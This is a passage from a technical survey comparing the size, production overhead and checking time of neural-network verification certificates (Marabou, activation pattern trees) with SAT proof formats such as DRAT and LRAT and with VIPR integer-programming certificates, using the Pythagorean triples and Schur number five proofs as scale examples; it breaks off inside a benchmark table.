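*TorchLean* (2026) takes a related approach in the Lean theorem prover. An external verifier supplies bounds, and a checker in Lean computes its own bounds and accepts the supplied ones only if they are no tighter than its own. For simple interval bounds, this takes one pass through the network. Verifiers like αβ-CROWN get tighter bounds by adjusting a slope for each undecided neuron, so a checker would need those slopes and a multiplier for each split to reproduce them.

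Nobody appears to have published measured sizes for certificates of this kind, but the figures for αβ-CROWN allow a rough estimate. With 230 leaves, 414 undecided neurons and 8 bytes per number, storing one slope per neuron at each leaf takes about 0.8 MB. The bounds on the hidden neurons need their own slopes, up to 414 for each of the 414 neurons, which take about 1.4 MB. The whole certificate therefore takes about 2 MB if all leaves share the same hidden bounds, but over 300 MB if αβ-CROWN recomputes them at every leaf.

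## SAT proofs that reach terabytes

Even 300 MB is tiny next to the largest SAT solver certificate, which takes up about two petabytes. SAT researchers call their certificates proofs, and they have been working to reduce the computation needed to check them for much longer than network verification researchers have.

### A log of learned clauses

A SAT solver decides whether a formula with true-or-false variables has a solution. The formula is a list of *clauses*, each of which requires at least one of its alternatives to be true. The clause x ∨ ¬y, for example, requires x to be true or y to be false. The solver guesses the value of a variable and derives the consequences by *unit propagation*. If all but one of a clause's alternatives are false, the last one must be true. If propagation makes every alternative in a clause false, the solver works out which guesses caused the conflict and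 adds a *learned clause* that excludes that combination. PICID's conflict clauses exclude combinations of neuron phases in the same way. The formula has no solution if the solver learns the empty clause, which has no alternatives and therefore can't be true.

Each learned clause follows from the clauses before it, so the list of learned clauses is already a proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives an example with four clauses: (1) x ∨ y, (2) x ∨ ¬y, (3) ¬x ∨ y and (4) ¬x ∨ ¬y. Two steps refute them:

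| Step | New clause | Hints | Why it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | If x is false, clause 1 makes y true, and clause 2 is then false |
| 6 | empty | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 is then false |

A file in DRAT, the standard format of the annual SAT Competition, lists the new clauses without the hints. To confirm a clause, the checker assumes its opposite and propagates until it reaches a conflict, but it has to find the relevant clauses itself. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) reports that a single step can take thousands of propagations. The paper's format, LRAT, adds the hints, so the checker only has to follow a list of the relevant clauses.

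LRAT therefore resembles Marabou's certificates, in which a proof vector specifies how to combine the equations. DRAT leaves some work to the checker, as an activation pattern tree does, but much less, because unit propagation takes only polynomial time.

Both formats also have lines that delete clauses, which reduces the checker's memory use and search time. Both let a step add a clause that doesn't follow from the formula, as long as it can't remove the last solution. Such steps can express symmetry breaking. For instance, if two colours are interchangeable, the solver may fix the colour of one number and skip the mirror-image half of the search.

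DRAT files can be text or binary. *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) gives a two-line example that takes 26 bytes as text and 12 in binary, and reports that binary files are typically about a third of the size of text files.

### Who computes the hints

In 2016, SAT solvers did not write hints, so another program had to add them. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), by Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, reports checking times for GRIT, the forerunner of LRAT, on 280 unsatisfiable problems from the SAT Competition. A checker written in C took 14 minutes to check all the files with hints. DRAT-trim, the usual checker for DRAT, took about 30 hours, or 130 times as long, to check the same proofs without hints.

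However, adding the hints took 78 hours, because a modified DRAT-trim first had to check every proof in the slow way. The hints saved time only when someone checked the same file again. Their main use was to make the checker simple enough to prove correct. A version generated from a formalization in the theorem prover Coq took about 52 hours on the 280 files, some 220 times as long as the C program. That version still relied on the programming language's unproven built-in code for sets. With proven code for sets, 20 of the 280 checks didn't finish within 20,000 seconds each.

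These slowdowns are of the same order as those of the Imandra checker for Marabou, and data structures again account for a large part of them. A formally verified checker can be much faster, though. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues tested two verified LRAT checkers on a proof that adds 68,667 clauses. The one from Coq took 8 minutes and 25 seconds, while one written in the theorem prover ACL2, with optimized data structures, took less than 9 seconds. That was almost as fast as the unverified checker DRAT-trim, which checked the original proof and added the hints.

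### Pythagorean triples: 200 terabytes

The proof with 68,667 clauses is a small part of a record-breaking proof. The *Boolean Pythagorean triples problem* asks whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither part contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that such a division exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Checking a valid division of the first 7,824 numbers takes a second, but the proof that none exists up to 7,825 took almost 200 TB, even though the simplified formula has only 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses.

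Their method, *cube-and-conquer*, combines two kinds of solver. The first tests the effects of possible splits and divides the problem into a million subproblems, each defined by a *cube*, a list of assumed values. It then splits these into billions of smaller cubes. The second solver refutes the smaller cubes by learning clauses, and it keeps what it has learned as it moves from one cube to the next within a subproblem.

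Splitting took 21,900 CPU hours and refuting the cubes took 13,200, together about two days on 800 cores. Better rules for choosing splits had already cut the total from an estimated 300,000 hours. DRAT-trim then checked the proofs of all one million subproblems in about 16,000 hours. The checking ratio is 0.46 only because the checker doesn't repeat the search for good splits. Checking took about 1.2 times as long as the refutation phase alone.

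A proof of this size is hard to share. Specialised clause compression followed by standard tools reduced it to 14 TB. Heule and colleagues published only the cubes, which take up 68 GB, about a three-thousandth of the full proof. The cubes form a tree, so the file needs only one new value per cube. A user runs the solver on the cubes to regenerate the DRAT proof, which takes about 13,000 hours, and then checks it in another 16,000. Together, these steps take less time than the original computation, which took 35,100 hours.

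The cube file is the SAT counterpart of an activation pattern tree. But the recipient's solver produces a full proof, which a separate checker verifies, so nobody has to trust that solver the way APTPchecker users have to trust Gurobi.

Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp regenerated the proof in this way to check it with their verified checker. The proof took up 175 TB without hints and 389 TB with them, even though DRAT-trim removes unneeded clauses when it adds hints. The verified checker took 2,608 CPU days to check the million subproblems and 12 minutes to confirm that the cubes cover every case. It read each proof piece by piece and never used more than 67 MB of memory, while DRAT-trim used up to 1.59 GB.

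### Schur number five: two petabytes

A year later, *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) solved a problem whose proof is about ten times as large. The problem asks for the largest n such that the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with five colours without any solution of a + b = c having all three numbers in the same colour. Heule found that the largest such n is 160.

The method was again cube-and-conquer, with about 10.3 million subproblems and 65 billion smaller cubes. The solver learned 11 trillion clauses. The computation took just over 14 CPU years, but less than three days on a cluster running 2,400 solvers in parallel.

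Heule divided the proof into three parts:

- A 35 MB proof shows that fixing the order of the colours is harmless. Without this step, the solver would have to go through all 120 permutations of the five colours.
- The main part refutes each of the 10.3 million subproblems separately. It takes up 0.88 PB in compressed DRAT and 2.18 PB in compressed LRAT.
- A 3 GB proof shows that the cubes cover every case.

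An ACL2 checker verified each part. For each subproblem, it also returned the formula and the clause it had read. Standard Unix tools compared these with the originals, which would have revealed any mix-up between files, and joined the pieces. Only the program that writes the original formula, about a dozen lines of C, has no formal proof.

Compression shrinks the DRAT files to about 45% of their size and the LRAT files to about 30%. Uncompressed, the main part would take about 2 PB in DRAT, without hints, and 7.3 PB in LRAT, with hints. The DRAT figure is roughly 180 bytes per learned clause, including deletions, whereas one dense proof vector takes 4,840 bytes for a network the size of an ACAS Xu network.

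The table compares the two problems, with CPU years and days converted to hours:

| | Pythagorean triples, DRAT-trim | Pythagorean triples, verified checker | Schur number five, verified checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving | 35,100 h | 35,100 h | 123,200 h |
| Proof without hints | almost 200 TB | 175 TB | about 2 PB |
| Proof with hints | none | 389 TB | about 7.3 PB |
| Adding hints | none | 20,900 h | 180,000 h |
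| Checking | 16,000 h | 62,600 h | 137,000 h |
| Checking ratio, with hints | 0.46 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The middle column uses the solving time of the original computation. The later team probably had processors of similar speed, since regenerating the proof took them 12,200 hours, close to the 13,000 hours Heule and colleagues report.

The last step of checking the Schur proof took 1.1 times as long as solving, and adding the hints took even longer. Heule's description of checking in the Schur paper as nearly as efficient as solving is therefore true only of the last step. Both verified checks took about two and a half times as long as the original computation.

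### Trimming a proof from the end

DRAT-trim checks a proof backwards, which lets it skip clauses that the refutation doesn't need. *Trimming Graphs Using Clausal Proof Optimization* (2019) describes the procedure:

1. The checker marks the empty clause at the end of the proof.
2. It goes through the proof in reverse. When it reaches a marked clause, it confirms the clause by unit propagation and marks every earlier clause that the propagation used.
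3. It skips unmarked clauses without checking them.
4. At the start of the proof, the marked learned clauses form a shorter proof, and the marked clauses of the formula form a smaller formula that also has no solution.

The number of steps the checker keeps depends on the order of propagation. Suppose that a solver refutes the four clauses from the earlier example by learning x, then y, then the empty clause. To confirm the empty clause, the checker could use the learned clauses x and y, which together contradict clause 4. It would then mark both and keep all three steps. But it could also derive y from x and clause 3, and reach the same contradiction without using the learned clause y. The learned clause y would then stay unmarked, and the proof would shrink to two steps. DRAT-trim propagates through marked clauses first, because using them again doesn't make the proof longer.

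The savings vary. In one DRAT-trim run shown on the web page *[SAT] UNSAT proofs* (2022), the tool kept 156,638 of 244,611 learned clauses, removing 36%. Pollitt, Fleury and Biere, who developed the newer tool Lrat-Trim, report in *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL* (2023) that it often makes proofs two to three times smaller. Marabou's lemma removal gives similar savings, shrinking certificates by a factor of 1.6 to 5.7.

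Lrat-Trim has an easier task than DRAT-trim because LRAT hints already name the clauses that each step uses. It can mark those clauses without propagation and without reading their contents. Marabou's proof vectors simplify its dependency analysis in the same way.

A checker that works backwards must hold the whole proof in memory. Lrat-Trim can also check forwards, which takes no more memory than solving did, but then it has to check every clause, needed or not.

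### Solvers that write their own hints

Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues expected in 2016 that writing LRAT directly would slow solvers down considerably, use much more memory and perhaps require complicated code. Pollitt and colleagues tried it with CaDiCaL, one of the leading solvers, and measured a slowdown of 5% on the unsatisfiable problems from the SAT Competition 2022. This is close to the 5.7% that Marabou needed for its proof vectors.

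Producing hints takes little extra work in both programs, for a similar reason. When CaDiCaL analyses a conflict, it starts with the clause that became false and combines it, one by one, with the clauses that forced the variables' values. The hint lists these clauses, so for most steps the solver only has to record the clauses it already uses.

Other techniques take more effort. If the formula implies that A, B and C always have the same value, CaDiCaL replaces all three with a single variable. In DRAT it can just write out the changed clauses, but LRAT requires a separate chain of hints to justify each one. Pollitt and colleagues still covered every technique in the solver within about two months, whereas Marabou's certificates still don't cover all of its components.

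Writing the hints directly makes the whole process much cheaper. The table shows the extra time for producing and checking a proof, as a share of solving time:

| Method | Extra time |
|---|---|
| DRAT, with hints added afterwards | 180% |
| FRAT, where the solver supplies only some of the hints | 125% |
| LRAT written by the solver | 30% |

For a problem that takes an hour to solve, confirming the answer adds 1 hour and 48 minutes (180%) with DRAT and 18 minutes (30%) with LRAT. The corresponding overhead for Marabou in 2022 was between 39% and 72%.

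Verified checkers have also become faster since 2023. One checker that reads the proof as a stream is as fast as Lrat-Trim, an optimized but unverified program, and uses about as much memory as the solver. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) aims for similar gains in zero-knowledge proof checking.

Hints also help with incremental solving, where a program sends the solver a series of related queries and the solver keeps its learned clauses between them. *Certifying Incremental SAT Solving* (2024) introduces a proof format for this and confirms that hints substantially reduce checking time.

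Incentives have probably contributed to this progress. In the SAT Competition, an unsatisfiable problem counts as solved only if the solver provides a proof that passes a checker. The competition for network verifiers has no such rule.

### Checking without storing a file

In parallel solvers, hundreds of threads exchange learned clauses, so a proof has to combine the reasoning of all of them. In an earlier method, each thread wrote its own partial proof. After solving, the program traced the needed clauses back through all the partial proofs and wrote them to one file for a single checker. *Trusted Scalable SAT Solving with On-The-Fly LRAT Checking* (Schreiber, 2024) reports that this method had a median slowdown of more than 330% on 76 cores and more than 750% on 1,216 cores, compared with solving without proofs.

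Schreiber instead checks every clause as soon as a solver learns it. Each solver thread sends its clauses and hints to its own checker process, and nothing goes to disk. The median slowdown hardly grew with the size of the machine, from 40% on 76 cores to 42% on 2,432 cores.

Each checker adds a cryptographic signature to every clause it has confirmed, using a secret key available only to the checkers and a few other trusted components. When one thread shares a clause with another, the receiving checker recomputes the signature and accepts the clause if the two match, instead of repeating the check. If a programming error or a flipped bit changes the clause on the way, the signatures almost certainly won't match. The checking code is short, but Schreiber had not formally verified it.

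Checking a proof in real time leaves no file that anyone else could check afterwards. *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving* (Götz, Dörr and Schreiber) describes this as the method's main limitation, whereas single proof files scale badly to large machines and long runs. The missing file may not matter to a company that tests new software every night and only needs to know that today's answer is right, but a regulator or a mathematician may want to check the proof years later.

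Marabou could use the same approach to save memory. If a checker confirmed each lemma and each leaf as soon as it was produced, Marabou could then discard the vectors and keep only the bounds. But the checker would have to check every lemma, including those that trimming would remove. On the CORA benchmark, where checking untrimmed certificates took longer than solving, the verifier would often have to wait for the checker.

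### Certificates for integer programs

SAT proofs contain no arithmetic. VIPR, a certificate format for mixed-integer linear programs, is closer to network verification, because a ReLU network can be written as such a program. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced the format, with a C++ checker and a version of the solver SCIP that uses exact arithmetic and writes VIPR files.

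A VIPR file contains the problem, followed by a list of derived constraints. As *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) explains, each constraint comes with the rule that produced it, the data for that rule and the assumptions it depends on. A small example is the question whether a whole number x can satisfy both (1) 2x ≥ 1 and (2) 2x ≤ 1:

| Step | Derived constraint | Rule and data | Assumptions |
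|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | x ≤ 0 | assumption | 3 |
| 4 | x ≥ 1 | assumption | 4 |
| 5 | 0 ≥ 1 | (1) minus 2 times (3) | 3 |
| 6 | 0 ≥ 1 | 2 times (4) minus (2) | 4 |
| 7 | 0 ≥ 1 | (5) and (6), as every whole number is at most 0 or at least 1 | none |

Steps 5 and 6 correspond to the proof vectors at two leaves of a Marabou certificate, and step 7 corresponds to the case split above them. In APTPchecker's encoding, the split would be on the variable s of a ReLU neuron.

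VIPR also allows rounding. Dividing constraint 1 by 2 gives x ≥ ½, and since x is a whole number, x ≥ 1 follows without any assumption. Subtracting constraint 2 from twice this bound gives 0 ≥ 1, so the proof takes two steps instead of five. Like one of Marabou's lemmas, the rounded bound makes a case split unnecessary.

Because each step lists the steps it uses, a program can trim a VIPR file by tracing back from the last line, as Lrat-Trim does with LRAT. But a VIPR step can take up much more space than an LRAT clause with hints, because it may combine hundreds of constraints, each with its own multiplier, and exact fractions have no fixed length. For SCIP 10, this has not made the total overhead prohibitive.

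A valid VIPR file proves only that the problem written at its start has no solution. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018), which used VIPR to support results in combinatorics, warns that a programming error can make this problem differ from the intended one. The researchers therefore verified the input separately from the solver's proof. The Schur proof has the same gap, but the unverified part is a dozen lines of C that a person can read. For a neural network, the program that translates the network file into constraints is longer, and its output contains thousands of weights, too many to check by eye.

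## Certificate sizes in bytes and per hour of solving

The Schur proof takes up petabytes, but it records 14 CPU years of solving, while Marabou solves an average ACAS Xu query in under five minutes. Converting Marabou's vectors to bytes and dividing by solving time suggests that network certificates are smaller mostly because verifiers run for less time, rather than because they write less per hour.

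### Marabou's certificates in gigabytes

Isac and colleagues count vectors and give no file sizes, so the number of bytes has to come from an estimate. With two equations per ReLU neuron and one per output, an ACAS Xu query has 605 equations and a CORA query has 2 × 1,750 + 10 = 3,510. With 8 bytes per number, the average untrimmed certificates take

302,021 × 605 × 8 bytes = 1.46 GB for ACAS Xu,
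49,202 × 3,510 × 8 bytes = 1.38 GB for CORA.

The same calculation for two smaller benchmarks, and for certificates after greedy removal, gives:

| Benchmark | Equations | Bytes per vector | Untrimmed | Trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 605 | 4,840 | 1.46 GB | 256 MB |
| CORA | 3,510 | 28,080 | 1.38 GB | 248 MB |
| SafeNLP | 258 | 2,064 | 114 MB | 21 MB |
| Robotics | 67 | 536 | 13.7 MB | 4.3 MB |

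CORA has a sixth as many vectors as ACAS Xu, but its vectors are almost six times as long, so the totals are nearly equal. Isac and colleagues split each CORA robustness question into nine queries, one for each wrong label and each with its own certificate. Certifying one image therefore takes about 12 GB before trimming and 2.2 GB after, at the average certificate size.

All these figures are upper estimates, because preprocessing removes some equations before the proof starts and the vectors may be mostly zeros. If a tenth of the entries are non-zero, storing only those entries at 12 bytes each shrinks the untrimmed ACAS Xu certificate from 1.46 GB to 0.22 GB. Isac and colleagues suggest that future work could remove dense vectors first, which might save more bytes than their current algorithms even if it removes fewer vectors.

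Files on disk can be larger or smaller than the estimate. The Imandra checker of Desmartin and colleagues reads JSON files, in which a number at full precision takes about 20 characters and a zero with its comma takes 2. Such a file therefore averages less than 8 bytes per number only if fewer than a third of the entries are non-zero. In the 2025 experiments with that checker, 456 of 506 certificates were under 5 MB. Those certificates contained no lemmas, and Marabou had solved the queries in 5 to 6 seconds on average.

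### Gigabytes per CPU-hour

Isac and colleagues ran each query on a single CPU, so running time equals CPU time. The ACAS Xu estimate is 1.46 GB in 266 seconds, or 19.8 GB per hour. The 266 seconds is an average over 82 UNSAT and 39 SAT queries. If the SAT queries had taken no time, the UNSAT queries would have averaged 392 seconds, and the rate would be 13.4 GB per hour. CORA's average covers only UNSAT queries, so it doesn't have this problem.

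| Certificate | Size | Solving time | GB per CPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, untrimmed | 1.46 GB | 266 s | 13–20 |
| ACAS Xu, trimmed | 0.26 GB | 295 s | 2.1–3.1 |
| CORA, untrimmed | 1.38 GB | 1,278 s | 3.9 |
| CORA, trimmed | 0.25 GB | 1,583 s | 0.56 |
| Pythagorean triples, no hints | 200 TB | 35,100 h | 5.7 |
| Pythagorean triples, with hints | 389 TB | 35,100 h | 11 |
| Schur number five, no hints | 2 PB | 123,200 h | 16 |
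| Schur number five, with hints | 7.3 PB | 123,200 h | 59 |

The untrimmed network certificates grow about as fast as the SAT proofs without hints. If Marabou wrote certificates at its ACAS Xu rate for as long as the Schur computation ran, it would produce between 1.7 and 2.4 PB.

A stricter comparison uses trimmed certificates on both sides. The Pythagorean triples proof with hints has been through DRAT-trim, and it is 1.5 million times as large as a trimmed ACAS Xu certificate. The solving time was 430,000 times as long, which leaves a factor of only 3.5 for the rate. Against CORA, the proof is 1.6 million times as large, of which the solving time accounts for a factor of 80,000 and the rate for a factor of 20. Trimmed network certificates do grow more slowly, then, but the shorter runs explain far more of the difference in size. (The processors also differ by several years, which these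 figures ignore.)

The rates are this close even though the solvers work very differently. The Schur computation produced about 25,000 learned clauses per CPU-second, each about 660 bytes including hints and deletions. Marabou produced only about 1,100 vectors per second on ACAS Xu and 39 on CORA, but each vector was 7 to 42 times as large as a clause.

Sparse storage would lower Marabou's rates, perhaps by a lot. In the extreme case where every vector had a single non-zero entry, a trimmed CORA certificate would take about 106 kB. The rate would then account for a factor of 46,000, still less than the factor of 80,000 from the solving time.

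### A check against the memory limits

The ACAS Xu experiments suggest that the vectors are not that sparse. Without trimming, 57 queries each used up 16 GB in less than five hours, or more than 3.2 GB per hour. Most of that memory probably held lemmas, because no query ran out of memory when Marabou deleted unused lemmas by dependency analysis alone, but some still did with the other two trimming methods. If these queries produced vectors at the average pace, Marabou needs at least a sixth of the space in the dense estimate. At that pace, sparse storage with ten non-zero entries per vector would have used only 0.5 GB per hour and taken more than 30 hours to fill 16 GB.

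The runs with dependency analysis are consistent with this. In 29 of them, Marabou ran for the full five hours without exceeding 16 GB, so its memory use grew by less than 3.2 GB per hour. The dense estimate for certificates trimmed this way is 2.3 to 3.4 GB per hour.

The estimate may be too high for CORA. At 3.9 GB per hour, five hours of solving would produce 19.5 GB, but 81 untrimmed queries reached the time limit and none ran out of memory. Either the vectors take less space than they would in dense storage, or checking took up part of the five hours.

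### Activation pattern trees in kilobytes

For αβ-CROWN, Duong and colleagues report a mean of 230 leaves per activation pattern tree, but not how many splits lead to each leaf. A balanced tree with 230 leaves has about 8 splits per leaf, so at 14 bytes per split the list of leaves takes

230 × 8 × 14 bytes = 26 kB.

If every split has a leaf on one side, the average path has about 115 splits, and the list takes 370 kB. The real figure should lie between these two.

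The file also declares each hidden neuron on its own line of about 26 bytes. For a network with 3,072 neurons, these lines take 80 kB, three times as much as the balanced tree. For small trees, the file's size therefore depends more on the network than on the search.

Duong and colleagues chart running times but give no average, so calculating an hourly rate requires another assumption. If finding the tree took one minute, the list of leaves would grow by 1.6 to 22 MB per hour of solving on a machine with a GPU, which does far more work in an hour than a single CPU.

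Converting Marabou's own searches gives a fairer comparison of the formats. The 2022 certificates for ACAS Xu averaged 12,900 leaves. A balanced tree of that size takes about 2.3 MB as a list of splits. The networks have 300 neurons, so no path can have more than 300 splits, and the list for even an unbalanced tree takes at most 50 MB. Dense proof vectors for the leaves alone take 62 MB. The 1.46 GB for the 2025 certificates, which come from a different set of queries, shows how much the lemmas add.

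### Equal sizes, unequal checking times

The untrimmed ACAS Xu and CORA certificates take up nearly the same space, but Marabou's checker needs 66 seconds for one and 1,633 seconds for the other. The reason is probably that a certificate stores the multipliers and not the equations. To check a vector, the checker multiplies it by the equations in the query, which contain the network's weights. The last column divides the checking time per vector by the number of weights:

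| Benchmark | Weights in the network | Checking time per vector | Time per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 448 | 0.013 ms | 28 ns |
| SafeNLP | 4,096 | 0.11 ms | 26 ns |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 0.22 ms | 17 ns |
| CORA | 573,500 | 33 ms | 58 ns |

The number of weights varies by a factor of almost 1,300, but the checking time per weight varies only by a factor of about 3.5. Vector length predicts checking time much less well. A CORA vector is 6 times as long as an ACAS Xu vector but takes 150 times as long to check. Removing a vector therefore saves far more time on a large network than its size in bytes suggests.

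A modern processor can multiply and add two numbers in about a nanosecond, so the checker probably spends most of its time on other things, such as looking up entries. A better program might check the same certificates several times faster.

### What each system stores and leaves to the checker

The table lists what each system stores for a leaf, or for a clause or cube in the case of SAT solvers:

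| System | Stored | Checker's work | Production overhead | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | One proof vector per leaf and one per lemma | Combine equations and compare with a bound | 5.7% | C++ checker, its rounding, preprocessing |
| Marabou, trimmed | The same, without unneeded lemmas | The same, for fewer vectors | A further 5% to 29% | The same |
| Marabou with the verified Imandra checker | One proof vector per leaf, no lemmas | The same, in exact fractions | Extra splits, cost not measured | Imandra, file reader, preprocessing |
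| Marabou with Alethe output | The vectors, rewritten as proof steps | Repeat each step in exact fractions | 43% more than native certificates | Carcara, preprocessing, the solver that fills any holes |
| Activation pattern tree | The splits leading to the leaf | Solve a mixed-integer program | "Minimal", no figure | Gurobi, Python checker and its translation of the network |
| SAT solver with LRAT | Each learned clause with its hints | Follow the hints | 5% | Program that writes the formula, and the checker if unverified |
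| SAT cube file | One new value per cube | Run the solver again, then check its proof | No figure | The same as for LRAT |

None of these overheads includes the speed a verifier loses when it switches off components that it can't certify.

Researchers disagree about how much to trust a checker. In 2022, Isac and colleagues proposed treating Marabou's checker as trusted code because it is much simpler than the verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a checker should meet a higher standard than the verifier, ideally with a proof that it is correct. Isac and colleagues also point out that verifiers assume the network computes without rounding. The program that runs in an aircraft does round, so its outputs can differ slightly from the ones in the certificate even if the checker is perfect.

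### Storing multipliers or searching again

A proof vector gives the checker a refutation of a leaf, while a list of splits only identifies the leaf, so the checker has to find the refutation itself. For a network with 3,072 ReLU neurons and 10 outputs, a dense vector takes 49 kB and a list of 8 splits takes 112 bytes, so leaving out the vector saves a factor of about 440 per leaf. The saving is limited because a vector never has more entries than there are equations, but the extra checking time has no practical limit, because αβ-CROWN's trees leave an average of 414 neurons undecided and the worst-case time to settle them doubles with each neuron.

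Recording more splits is a poor substitute for recording multipliers. Ten further splits below each of the 230 leaves would produce about 235,000 leaves and a 59 MB file but directly settle only 10 of the 414 neurons. If linear reasoning is enough to refute the original leaves, the certificate needs only a proof vector for each, which takes about 11 MB in total. Otherwise it also needs lemmas or more splits, which make up most of Marabou's certificates.

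In practice, searching again can still be faster. It was faster on the 54 problems from Marabou, where the checker with stored multipliers also had to go through every lemma.

The rate per CPU-hour also affects whether it makes sense to send a certificate. A connection of one gigabit per second moves 450 GB per hour. If one core can regenerate 15 GB of proof per hour, as in the Pythagorean triples problem, then a recipient with more than 30 cores can regenerate the proof faster than they can download it. The full 200 TB would take 18 days to download, and the compressed 14 TB about 31 hours. With 800 cores, the recipient can rebuild the proof from the 68 GB of cubes in 16 hours. For Marabou, downloading is faster, because its search with certificates runs on one core. The average ACAS Xu certificate takes 12 seconds to download, while solving the query again takes more than four minutes.

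## Whether certificate cost grows faster than solving cost

Certificates of a few hundred megabytes are manageable, but they would become an obstacle if the resources they require grew faster than those needed for solving. A certificate's size can't grow faster than the running time of the verifier that writes it, but it does grow faster than the memory the search needs. Checking time should rise in proportion to solving time on any one network, though the ratio of checking time to solving time appears to be higher on larger networks.

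### Running time limits size

If a verifier writes at most r bytes per second, a run of t seconds produces at most r·t bytes, so the size of a certificate written out in full grows at most linearly with running time. This holds even if the number of leaves is exponential in the number of neurons, because the verifier has to visit every leaf.

Certificate size can also grow more slowly than running time. By the estimates in the previous section, the average untrimmed certificate is nearly the same size for ACAS Xu (1.46 GB) and CORA (1.38 GB), but Marabou takes more than three times as long on an UNSAT query for CORA. The CORA network is larger and each LP solver step takes longer, so Marabou writes fewer bytes per hour.

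Within ACAS Xu, growth doesn't seem to level off on harder queries. Without trimming, Marabou reached the memory limit before the time limit on every query it failed to solve.

### Memory grows with every finished leaf

Marabou searches depth first, finishing one branch before it starts the next. Isac and colleagues describe how it backtracks by removing the latest split and returning to the earlier bounds. The search therefore needs to store only the data for the current node and the splits on the path to it. A path can't have more splits than the network has ReLU neurons, so this memory has a fixed limit however long the search runs.

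To build the certificate, however, Marabou keeps the vector of every finished leaf until the search ends. The table shows the effect for balanced trees on a network the size of those in ACAS Xu, with dense vectors of 605 entries and no lemmas. The figures are based on an assumed 30 milliseconds of solving per leaf, a rough estimate that combines the 2022 leaf count with the 2025 running times.

| Splits on the current path | Leaves | Vectors to keep | Solving time |
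|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 5 MB | 31 seconds |
| 20 | 1 million | 5 GB | 9 hours |
| 30 | 1 billion | 5 TB | 1 year |

Ten more splits add almost nothing to the memory needed for the search, but they multiply the memory needed for the certificate by about a thousand. Trimming removes only lemmas, so it doesn't change this difference in growth.

Marabou could avoid the problem by writing each leaf to disk as soon as it is finished. The checker also goes through the tree depth first, so it needs the leaves in the order the search produces them. Lemmas are a little harder, because a later leaf may need one. Marabou could keep each lemma in memory until a refutation first uses it, then write it to disk. If the search leaves that part of the tree without using the lemma, Marabou could delete it. Only unused lemmas on the current path would then take up memory. The next part derives a rough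 average of about 11 lemmas per node for ACAS Xu. At that rate, a path of 300 splits would hold about 3,300 lemmas, or 16 MB.

The contrast is weaker for verifiers that don't search depth first. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes branch and bound as working through a list of unresolved subproblems. If a verifier processes a whole level of the tree at once, this list can have as many entries as the tree has leaves, so the search needs a lot of memory. An activation pattern tree adds little to that, about 0.3 GB for a million leaves with 20 splits each.

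### A model of checking time

Suppose a certificate has L leaves and K lemmas, the checker takes c seconds per vector, and the verifier takes s seconds per leaf, including all the work at the nodes above it. Then

checking time = (L + K)·c,
solving time = L·s,
checking ratio = (1 + K/L)·c/s.

The model assumes that all vectors take equally long to check and ignores the time needed to compare the tree with the query. It also assumes that solving time is proportional to the size of the tree. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) supports this last assumption, noting that the number of subproblems is often a good approximation of the total time spent computing bounds.

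Without lemmas, the ratio is c/s, which is usually tiny because checking a vector takes one pass through the equations, while solving a leaf takes many LP steps. On ACAS Xu, c is about 0.22 milliseconds and s is about 30 milliseconds, so checking the leaves alone would take less than 1% of the solving time. But the average certificate has roughly 22 lemmas per leaf, which raises the ratio to about 0.17.

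The ratio exceeds 1 when

K/L > s/c − 1.

With the ACAS Xu figures, this would take about 140 lemmas per leaf. On a network where s is only ten times c, it would take just over nine. Lemmas can have this effect because the verifier often needs little computation to derive them. It applies a ReLU rule to a bound it has already computed and stores the vector it already has, but the checker has to combine the equations from scratch.

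Under the model, the time per vector, c, also shouldn't change much as queries on the same network get harder, because all vectors have the same length and the checker combines them with the same equations. The number of lemmas per leaf, K/L, is also limited. Isac and colleagues describe a tree in which each node has its own sequence of lemmas. A binary tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, so if the verifier derives q lemmas per node on average, K/L is just under 2q. (The 11 lemmas per node for ACAS Xu come from this relation.) Going from one leaf to a million therefore at most doubles K/L, unless q rises. However, q may well fall, because more neurons have a fixed phase further down the tree.

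The remaining variable is s. Subqueries deep in the tree have fewer undecided neurons and may be quicker to solve, which would raise the ratio slightly. Checking time should still grow roughly in proportion to solving time on a given network.

Speeding up a verifier can raise the ratio. If a new LP solver halves s and leaves the tree unchanged, the ratio doubles, even though checking takes no longer. A slower checker also raises the ratio, by increasing c. The Imandra checker's ratios of 4.56 and 4.76 are an example, since its certificates contained no lemmas.

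### Checking ratios on six benchmarks

Isac and colleagues reported solving and checking times for six benchmarks in their 2025 trimming experiments. Dividing the average checking time by the average solving time gives a checking ratio of 0.04 for MaxLeaky, 0.16 for CERSYVE, 0.25 for ACAS Xu and 1.28 for CORA. Only the CORA figure is a true checking ratio, because the other solving times also cover SAT queries.

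The published counts of SAT and UNSAT queries still give a lower limit on the checking ratio. The average solving time for UNSAT queries is highest if the SAT queries took no time, which for ACAS Xu gives the 392 seconds from the previous section. The checking ratio for ACAS Xu is therefore at least 66.4/392 = 0.17. The table applies the same calculation to every benchmark, in order of solving time. The last column is for certificates after greedy removal.

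| Benchmark | Neurons | Solving time per UNSAT query, at most | Published averages divided | Checking ratio, at least | At least, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 32 | 6 s | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
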